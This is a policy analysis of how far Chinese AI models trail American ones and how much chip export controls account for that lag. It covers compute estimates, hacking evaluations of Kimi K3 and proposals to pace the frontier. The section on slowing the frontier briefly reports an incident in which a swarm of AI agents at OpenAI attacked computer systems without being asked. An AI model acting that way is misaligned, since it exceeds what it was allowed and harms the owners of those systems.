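Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China has therefore added about a seventh as much as the United States, so f is about 1/7. Official Chinese figures give a similar amount for China. Chi and Xu report that these figures put the country's AI computing capacity at 2,592 exaFLOP per second at the end of September 2026, which equals about 2.6 million H100s if the operations are 16-bit.

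Chinese companies also rent compute abroad. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the amount at about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026. Adding that to the 2.6 million raises f to about a fifth. The true value may be higher, because customs records and official surveys probably miss some smuggled chips.

You can't tell from national totals how much compute one lab can use. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says the United States has 14.3 million AI chips and China has 4.6 million, but argues that China only needs to gather enough for one leading lab. A tenth of 2.6 million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 11 days. But China's chips belong to many companies and come from makers whose software isn't compatible. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China, yet it has about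 7 per cent as much compute as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world (Cottier and Bye, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026).

The growth rates also need updating. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from the old rate of 4.5. The compute used in frontier training runs seems to have grown even more slowly. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 two and a half years later, or growth of about 1.6-fold a year, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, g is 7.5. But McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to algorithms, and if algorithms now improve a little over fivefold a year, g returns to 13.5.

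| Way of measuring f | f | Lag if g is 7.5 | Lag if g is 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute acquired since 2022 | 1/7 | 12 months | 9 months |
| The same, with rented chips | 1/5 | 10 months | 7 months |
| Horinger against Colossus 2 | 1/14 | 16 months | 12 months |
| Kimi K3 against a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 1/10 to 1/4 | 9 to 14 months | 7 to 11 months |
| Kimi K3 against Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1/50 to 1/22 | 18 to 23 months | 14 to 18 months |

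Grok 4, released in July 2025, is the largest training run in Epoch AI's data, but it is a poor stand-in for the frontier because it scored below GPT-5, which used an eighth as much compute. The fourth row is a better stand-in, although many Claude models used much less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would raise f and shorten the predicted lag.

Nearly all the predictions are longer than the measured lag of four to eight months, so the compute gap is more than large enough to account for the whole lag. It is harder to explain why Chinese labs are so close. Two likely reasons are distillation and copying, and faster progress than the predictions assume. With f at a seventh, a six-month lag would require g to be 49, which means algorithms would have to improve about 20-fold a year. That rate seems too high for faster progress to be the whole explanation.

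### The lag without the restrictions

Even if the compute gap is large enough to explain the lag, the restrictions may not be the cause, because a shortage of money could have produced the same gap. Alibaba spends about a sixth as much as Amazon, and China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States. On those figures alone, Chinese companies have about as much compute as they can afford.

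The similarity is misleading, however. Alibaba's chief executive considered cutting investment after the November rule on remote access, so the restrictions hold down Chinese spending. Companies also get less for their money when they buy slower chips, pay smugglers or rewrite their software for Huawei's chips. And some of China's compute came through channels that the restrictions were meant to close.

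Proposals to sell China more chips give an idea of what it would have without the restrictions. CFR, an American think tank that opposes such sales, considers the export of 3 million H200s in 2026. It calculates that these would provide more AI compute than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so they would raise China's total from 3.6 million H100 equivalents, including rented chips, to 6.6 million. In the simple model this shortens the lag by

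ln(6.6/3.6) / ln(g)

which is between 2.8 and 3.6 months. At $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, the purchase would cost $120 billion, more than twice Alibaba's three-year plan, so Chinese companies might not have bought so many in one year. The 750,000 H200s that Washington reportedly licensed would shorten the lag by only about a month.

These figures leave out some effects. Without restrictions, Chinese companies could have been buying freely since 2022, and would now want Blackwells, which are much faster than H200s. Huawei could have kept ordering from TSMC. But Chinese labs would have had less reason to save compute, though any lab would want most of the savings they made.

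The restrictions probably account for two to four months of a lag of about six. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia chips, Chinese labs would probably still be a few months behind, because they have smaller budgets and started later. This estimate depends heavily on how many chips they would have bought, which nobody can observe directly. But the companies' own reports make it hard to believe that the restrictions had no effect. Alibaba's engineers had little compute left for research, Tencent admitted that its next model would take longer, and MiniMax put off training that it expected to be useful.

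### Whether the lag will grow

So far neither the lag nor China's share of compute has shown a clear trend. Chinese official figures show AI computing up 146 per cent in the year to September 2026, or about 2.5-fold, which matches Epoch AI's rate for the world. With China's share (f) roughly constant, the simple model predicts a roughly constant lag. However, Epoch AI finds that the leading American labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, are adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Their share can't rise for ever, and once they use most of the world's AI chips, their growth will depend on how fast factories can make more.

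Forecasts of China's AI compute differ. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of the world total will rise from about 11 per cent to 15 per cent by 2031. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and perhaps only 1 per cent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory, roughly halving the ratio each year. If China had to rely on Huawei alone, its lag would grow by three to four months a year. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) expects Huawei's chips to improve substantially by 2030 but considers the company unlikely to catch up. Which forecast is right could depend on China's access to foreign memory and its remote access to chips abroad.

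The November rule could test the model. If the rule cut Chinese companies off from the million H100 equivalents they rent, their total would fall from 3.6 million to 2.6 million. Under the model, that would add 1.5 to 2 months to the lag and put China about eight months behind, close to the nine months that Ahmed warns of. The effect on training may be larger, as Tencent's executives suggested. Stricter enforcement against smuggling would increase the lag only gradually, since the chips already in China would keep working.

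Slow chips may also become a greater handicap as training runs grow. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s could take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which would use more electricity and be much harder to coordinate. McCandlish's disclosure weakens this argument a little, because a lab can evidently reach the frontier without runs of that size.

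AI is starting to do AI research, which could raise g. If the resulting improvements spread quickly, the lag in months would shrink. With f at a seventh, raising g from 13.5 to 100 would cut the predicted lag from nine months to five. American labs would still have seven times as much effective compute as Chinese labs, but they would have been at China's level more recently.

By the same arithmetic, a constant lag is more worrying for China when progress is fast. A six-month lag means a 3.7-fold gap in effective compute if g is 13.5 and a tenfold gap if g is 100. There are signs that progress at the frontier has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict the company's own code before post-training. The models' error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026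 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A five-month lag therefore meant a difference in error of about 0.009 at the old rate and means about 0.065 at the new one. This is one company's test on one kind of text, and it is uncertain how much more useful a model becomes when its error falls by a given amount.

Secrecy would widen the gap further. Pilz and colleagues suggest that once AI can speed up research, the labs with the most compute could run more and better automated researchers, whose discoveries would extend their lead. Suppose AI helps American labs improve their algorithms ninefold a year, while Chinese labs, with older models and fewer chips to run them on, manage fivefold. China's lag would then grow by more than two months a year, even if its share of compute held steady.

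American labs are already withholding strong models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic has published results for three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. No Chinese lab has published comparable figures for its unreleased models.

Labs could also choose to slow the frontier down. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that each lab limit how capable its models become until it can better understand and monitor them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) supports shared measures for doing so at Anthropic. If American labs alone slowed down, China's lag would shrink even if its chip supply didn't change.

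## What a coalition without China can and cannot achieve

Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six months, and the chip restrictions probably account for two to four of those months. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on the coalition's goal. It may be long enough to repair vulnerable software before attackers get a new model, but it won't keep China from eventually getting an equally capable one.

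### Keeping a lead

The fullest case for tighter controls is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that describes two possible futures. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States leaves the gaps open, Chinese models trail by a few months, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces.

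Anthropic expects AI to become powerful enough by 2028 to transform economies and militaries. It mainly fears that AI could replace the many people authoritarian governments now need for surveillance and repression. It believes Chinese labs have the talent to compete but not the chips, and that they have kept up by smuggling hardware, renting it abroad and distilling American models. Anthropic would gain commercially from the policies it recommends.

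Washington has since adopted some of them. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to restrict remote access. The Senate had still not passed the bill by November, when the Commerce Department issued its own rule. Anthropic also wants tighter limits on the sale and servicing of older lithography machines, which would require Dutch cooperation.

A lead of 12 to 24 months would be hard to reach through chips alone. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. In the simple model of the lag, where effective compute grows 7.5- to 13.5-fold a year, an 11-fold gap puts China 11 to 14 months behind. A 24-month lag would require at least a 56-fold gap.

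Even 11 months may be too high. The same model predicts a lag of nine to 12 months from today's sevenfold gap, but the measured lag is about six. If copying and other means kept shortening the lag by the same proportion, an 11-fold gap would lengthen it only to a little over seven months. So Anthropic's range is plausible only if American companies also stop most distillation, as Anthropic proposes. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, expects a lead "measured in years, not months" if Washington fully cuts off China's access to American chips, models and chipmaking tools.

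The value of a lead also depends on how quickly a country can use it. Anthropic argues that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He has studied more than ten earlier technologies with similarly broad uses and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years to affect national power, a six-month lead in models matters little, and the long-run drawbacks of the controls matter more. The drawbacks Ding names are that China builds its own advanced chip industry and that supply chains shift out of reach of future controls.

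Ding's history is good evidence about whole economies and armies, but weaker evidence about uses that need only a few skilled organisations, such as hacking and AI research. Anthropic's Mythos Preview helped Firefox's makers fix more security faults in one month than in all of 2025. AI research takes place in perhaps a dozen companies that already build the models, so using AI for it does not require farms and hospitals to reorganise. But Ding points out that even a three-person OpenAI team that had AI write all its code needed new working habits, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the results.

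If AI takes over much of AI research, a lead of the same number of months would matter more, because the frontier would move further in that time. With research five times as fast, a six-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace. This acceleration may have begun. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors.

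Like Pilz and colleagues, Anthropic expects a lead in compute to compound, because more compute also helps labs develop better algorithms. So far, though, Chinese labs have learned many of those algorithms in other ways.

A bigger lead might also make American companies more careful. Anthropic argues that companies in a close race release models faster and test them less, and that governments hesitate to regulate. It adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of last year. Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would be safer, and cites a theoretical study in which adding competitors sometimes reduces the danger. The outcome probably depends on what the leader does. A company a year ahead of China could spend three extra months on testing and still be ahead, but restrictions on China don't stop American labs from racing one another.

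Several critics accept controls but doubt how long they can work. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress in April 2026 that the controls slow China in the near term but probably won't halt its progress, and that they have spurred its chip industry. He would keep them but put most of the effort into strengthening American AI, for instance with more electricity and better open models. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, similarly argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that "running faster" has always been the better answer. He says controls that are too loose let technology leak to rivals, while overly strict ones cost American companies revenue and push buyers towards substitutes, as has happened with night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption.

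A government might also want more than a lead in models. Michael Horowitz, another fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the contest to put AI to use is more important, and that a country can win it with cheap, second-tier models. Chan likewise describes a Chinese strategy that focuses more on cheap models, robots and factories than on the frontier. Ding thinks China is worse at putting AI to use than Americans fear, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. The coalition's chip controls can affect this contest mainly by limiting how much AI China can run.

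### Limiting how much AI China can run

Chip shortages show most clearly in what Chinese companies can offer their users. McGuire points out that DeepSeek admitted it could not serve V4-Pro to most customers at launch, so the model's low price meant little. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after releasing K3. Both companies had models within months of the frontier but too few chips to serve everyone who wanted to use them.

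Chinese labs can narrow a lag in model quality by copying methods, and an old American capability gets cheaper to reproduce each year, but neither relieves a shortage of chips. If two countries have equally good models, the one with seven times as many chips can run about seven times as many copies. More efficient software helps both countries and leaves that ratio unchanged, so China can raise its share only by getting more or better chips.

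China could run about three million AI agents at once on a quarter of its 2.6 million H100 equivalents, while the United States could run more than 20 million on the same share of its chips. These estimates assume that each agent runs Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, and generates 100 tokens a second. That takes about 2.1 × 10¹³ operations a second, so an H100 working at 10 per cent of its top speed, a modest rate for inference, could support about five agents.

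Twenty million agents could do far more office work or research than three million, so the controls limit how much China's economy can gain from AI. They limit the Chinese state much less, because an intelligence agency that wanted 10,000 agents would need only about 2,000 H100s, which Beijing could take from a commercial data centre. American officials have given military and intelligence uses as a main reason for the restrictions, yet the armed forces would be among the last users in China to run short of chips. A shortage could still slow larger military projects, such as training specialised models or running millions of simulated battles.

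The controls also don't limit the use of Chinese models elsewhere. Companies abroad can run China's open-weight models on Nvidia chips. According to Ding, the American search company Perplexity has offered its subscribers Kimi K2.5, and Chan reports that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Qwen. After K3 came out, President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, as reported in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Chip controls can't substitute for such restrictions on models, which would have their own enforcement problems.

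Denying China chips has still worked better at limiting its computing capacity than at achieving other aims. How long that limit lasts depends on Chinese chip production. Chan cites plans to produce 750,000 Huawei Ascend 950PR chips and 500,000 Cambricon chips in 2026. Each Huawei chip is equivalent to about half an H100, so the Huawei chips would add roughly 375,000 H100 equivalents, or a seventh of what China has now. Output on this scale would let China run more AI each year, but its share of computing capacity might not rise because the American stock is also growing.

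### Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading

Two days after Moonshot released K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China's lag had shrunk to nearly "a matter of weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Five days later, the British and American governments published joint tests of the model's hacking ability, which showed a much wider gap in that area.

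One test was AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The other gave each model 41 known faults in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and asked it to turn them into working attacks. These are the results UK AISI and CAISI published:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 to 7 |
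| Overall score on the Chrome faults | 24% | 32% | – |
| Faults turned into full control of the program, of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |

The difference is more striking on the Chrome faults. K3 made progress on many of them but never reached the most serious outcome, in which the browser runs code of the attacker's choosing. The best American models reached it about half the time.

K3's single success on the network matters more than its average, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a one-in-ten chance of success, 22 attempts give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. A real company might notice the early failures and block later attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a way through. The testers therefore concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended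 networks once someone had given it a way in. They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, four days after the results came out. From then on, no government could withdraw the model, and users could train away any safeguards it had. Chip restrictions may have delayed or weakened K3, but they did not affect who could download it.

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains why this aim is harder than keeping a lead. She distinguishes frontier targets, which concern the best models at a given date, from fixed-capability targets, which concern a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid. Training at the frontier takes huge clusters of the newest chips, so export controls can reduce the number of countries that can do it. But once someone has reached a given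 level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly.

If a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for it to a third each year, then three years later a model with that ability would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is about two months on the cluster that trained DeepSeek V3. To keep preventing such models, the coalition would have to control smaller numbers of chips, and older ones, as time went on.

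Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, real nuclear controls have required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and partial enforcement is possible only because bombs depend on enriched uranium. A released model has no such physical ingredient to control.

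Toner instead proposes treating the lag as an adaptation buffer, the time governments have to prepare between learning that frontier models can do something dangerous and almost anyone being able to do it. For hacking, she suggests training the operators of power grids and water systems, building new AI abilities into defensive software before attackers have them, and planning how to recover from large attacks. For biological weapons, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had argued more broadly, a little earlier, that societies should reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread to a given extent.

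The buffer for hacking was about four to seven months in 2026, according to the British institute's estimates for open models. Denying chips to China probably accounted for part of it, perhaps half if the two-to-four-month figure also applies to hacking. The makers of Firefox used that time well, but few operators of old industrial equipment could replace their equipment in half a year.

Governments can also lengthen a buffer without restricting chips, by spotting a dangerous ability earlier or delaying its release. The American government briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in 2026. Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, said the aim was to protect infrastructure (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). Toner warns that none of this may be enough if several dangers arrive within a few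 years, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

The clearest recent restraint on a Chinese model came from its developer. When Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro, it removed hacking material from parts of the training but kept ordinary programming tasks. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software faults, against 90.5 per cent for a version trained without this change, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

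A fall of under ten points is modest, and others could train some of the lost skill back into the open weights. But chip denial did not cause the decision. If anything, Moonshot acted because its model had come close enough to the frontier for the question to arise. Other Chinese developers could do the same voluntarily or because Beijing required it, and the coalition can influence that only by persuasion or agreement. Chan points out that an attacker can split a task between American and Chinese models so that neither company sees all of it. He wants the two countries to consider common safety rules and a way to share warnings about suspicious users.

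### Slowing the frontier down

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that companies increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He was reacting to the speed of recent progress and to an incident in which a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI attacked computer systems without being asked to. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on safety research before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. His plan starts with placing outside evaluators in each company, then moves to common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally to coordination with governments such as China's.

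Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already rejected a pause on 8 September, saying, "We can’t pause. You can’t, because the Chinese won’t pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, 2026). Whether he is right depends on how long a pause lasts and how far ahead the members are when it begins.

If all the coalition's labs stopped improving their models today and Chinese labs kept advancing at the frontier's past pace, China would reach the old frontier in the time it now lags behind, about six months. Chinese labs could arrive sooner by copying, because the members' best models would stay the same while Chinese labs collected their answers. They would take longer if their past progress depended on a steady supply of new American models and methods.

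A slowdown gives more time than a halt. Let s be the members' new pace and v the Chinese pace, both as a fraction of the frontier's old pace. Then China catches up after

time = L / (v − s)

provided that v is larger than s. With a lag of six months, the formula gives:

| Members' pace | China at half the old pace | China at the old pace | China at one and a half times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
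| Complete halt | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Half the old pace | Never | 12 months | 6 months |
| Three-quarters of the old pace | Never | 24 months | 8 months |

The members could therefore run at half speed for a year before losing their lead, if China kept up the old pace. This would gain them six months compared with carrying on as before, as much as a complete halt would. In every row of the middle column, the time gained equals the original lead. A slowdown by members alone uses up their lead to make time for safety, and denial can lengthen that lead. To gain Amodei's year without falling behind, they would need a lead of about a year, the bottom of Anthropic's range for 2028.

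People who favour slowing down disagree mainly about how fast China would advance. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. mtslive's *America First* goes further and asks whether the United States could pace AI alone, since the need for coordination rests on the fear that China would otherwise overtake it.

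The delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 gives them some support, if American safeguards against distillation caused it. So does scaling01's projection that China would take 11 months to match Mythos Preview. But Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have developed many of their own methods, and Chinese labs would have a strong reason to invest more if they saw the leaders stop. Chinese labs would probably progress more slowly at first than the leaders did before stopping, but assuming half that pace would be optimistic. Coalition members could also resume development if China got close, provided they had kept their staff and chips ready.

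A lasting limit on the most capable models is pointless if any excluded state can eventually pass it. A Fudan University analysis concludes that a meaningful pause would need both American and Chinese labs to act under the same conditions. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Amodei also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

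The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a detailed proposal for such a system. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the plan would include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing. The planners think this is feasible because about 99 per cent of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. They estimate that the first monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars and add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips would be too small to keep up.

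The planners give their own proposal, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does. Such a plan would also require the United States to give up some of its lead and accept foreign checks on its data centres. Excluding China requires neither concession and can start immediately, but it can achieve only a temporary slowdown.

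Excluding China may also make a later agreement harder to verify. Toner thinks features built into AI chips could one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China, though they need much more technical work. Ding warns that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, particularly if this kind of verification turns out to be useful. As Chinese labs move to Huawei's chips, features built into Nvidia's chips would cover less of China's compute. Beijing would have to put similar features into Chinese chips and let others inspect them.

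### Using denial to bring China in

Some people want to use the restrictions to get China to agree to an AI deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for extending the American lead, partly to give the United States more leverage in negotiations, and for developing verification at the same time. Anthropic thinks safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

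Denial gives leverage only if China wants what the coalition holds back and expects to get it by agreeing. There is strong evidence that Chinese companies want American chips. They rent the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad, and smugglers have taken large risks to bring in more. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". After the November rule, Alibaba's chief executive said he might cut the company's data centre plans.

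Beijing wants the chips less consistently. It kept the H200 out for about half a year and then admitted small numbers, so it was willing to accept a slower AI industry in return for less dependence on foreign chips. In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Beijing presumably expects other countries to want its technology and intends to use it in bargaining. The July 2025 deal over chip design software and rare earth magnets is a precedent.

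The draft rules don't give Chinese labs any extra chips, though, and the H200 ban ended when training suffered. Beijing would probably make some concessions for compute, but much smaller ones than a permanent limit on its own AI. In the simple model, three million H200s would shorten China's lag by only about three months, so chips alone seem a poor trade for accepting second place.

The second condition is harder for the coalition to meet. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place whatever Beijing does, it gains no chips by cooperating. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if Washington wanted China's help on safety while restricting its compute. Amodei's position makes sense if China has its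 own reasons to fear uncontrolled AI. China could then agree to a safety deal without getting chips in return, but the controls would not be its reason for agreeing.

Chinese officials have so far responded with hostility to the demand for tighter controls. A foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" after Amodei's September essay, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) had already objected that Anthropic was urging Washington to slow China down instead of calling for dialogue. These public statements are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in private, since a government that expects to bargain has good reason to call the restrictions unjust and useless.

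The two governments have kept talking. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the White House's account of a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The chip restrictions didn't prevent these agreements, but there is no sign that they led to them. None of the agreements limits how capable a model may become.

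If the coalition does want to trade, remote access to compute would be a better offer than chips. Once Nvidia has shipped an H200 to China, nobody can take it back if Beijing breaks its word. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese company the same day, and can see roughly how much compute the company is using. The November rule already lets Washington approve such arrangements case by case, so Washington could make approval depend on safety tests or limits on training. Beijing would dislike relying on a supply that Washington could cut off, and each improvement in Huawei's chips makes the offer less attractive. A coalition that wants to trade therefore has reason to make the offer early, while Chinese labs still badly need foreign compute.
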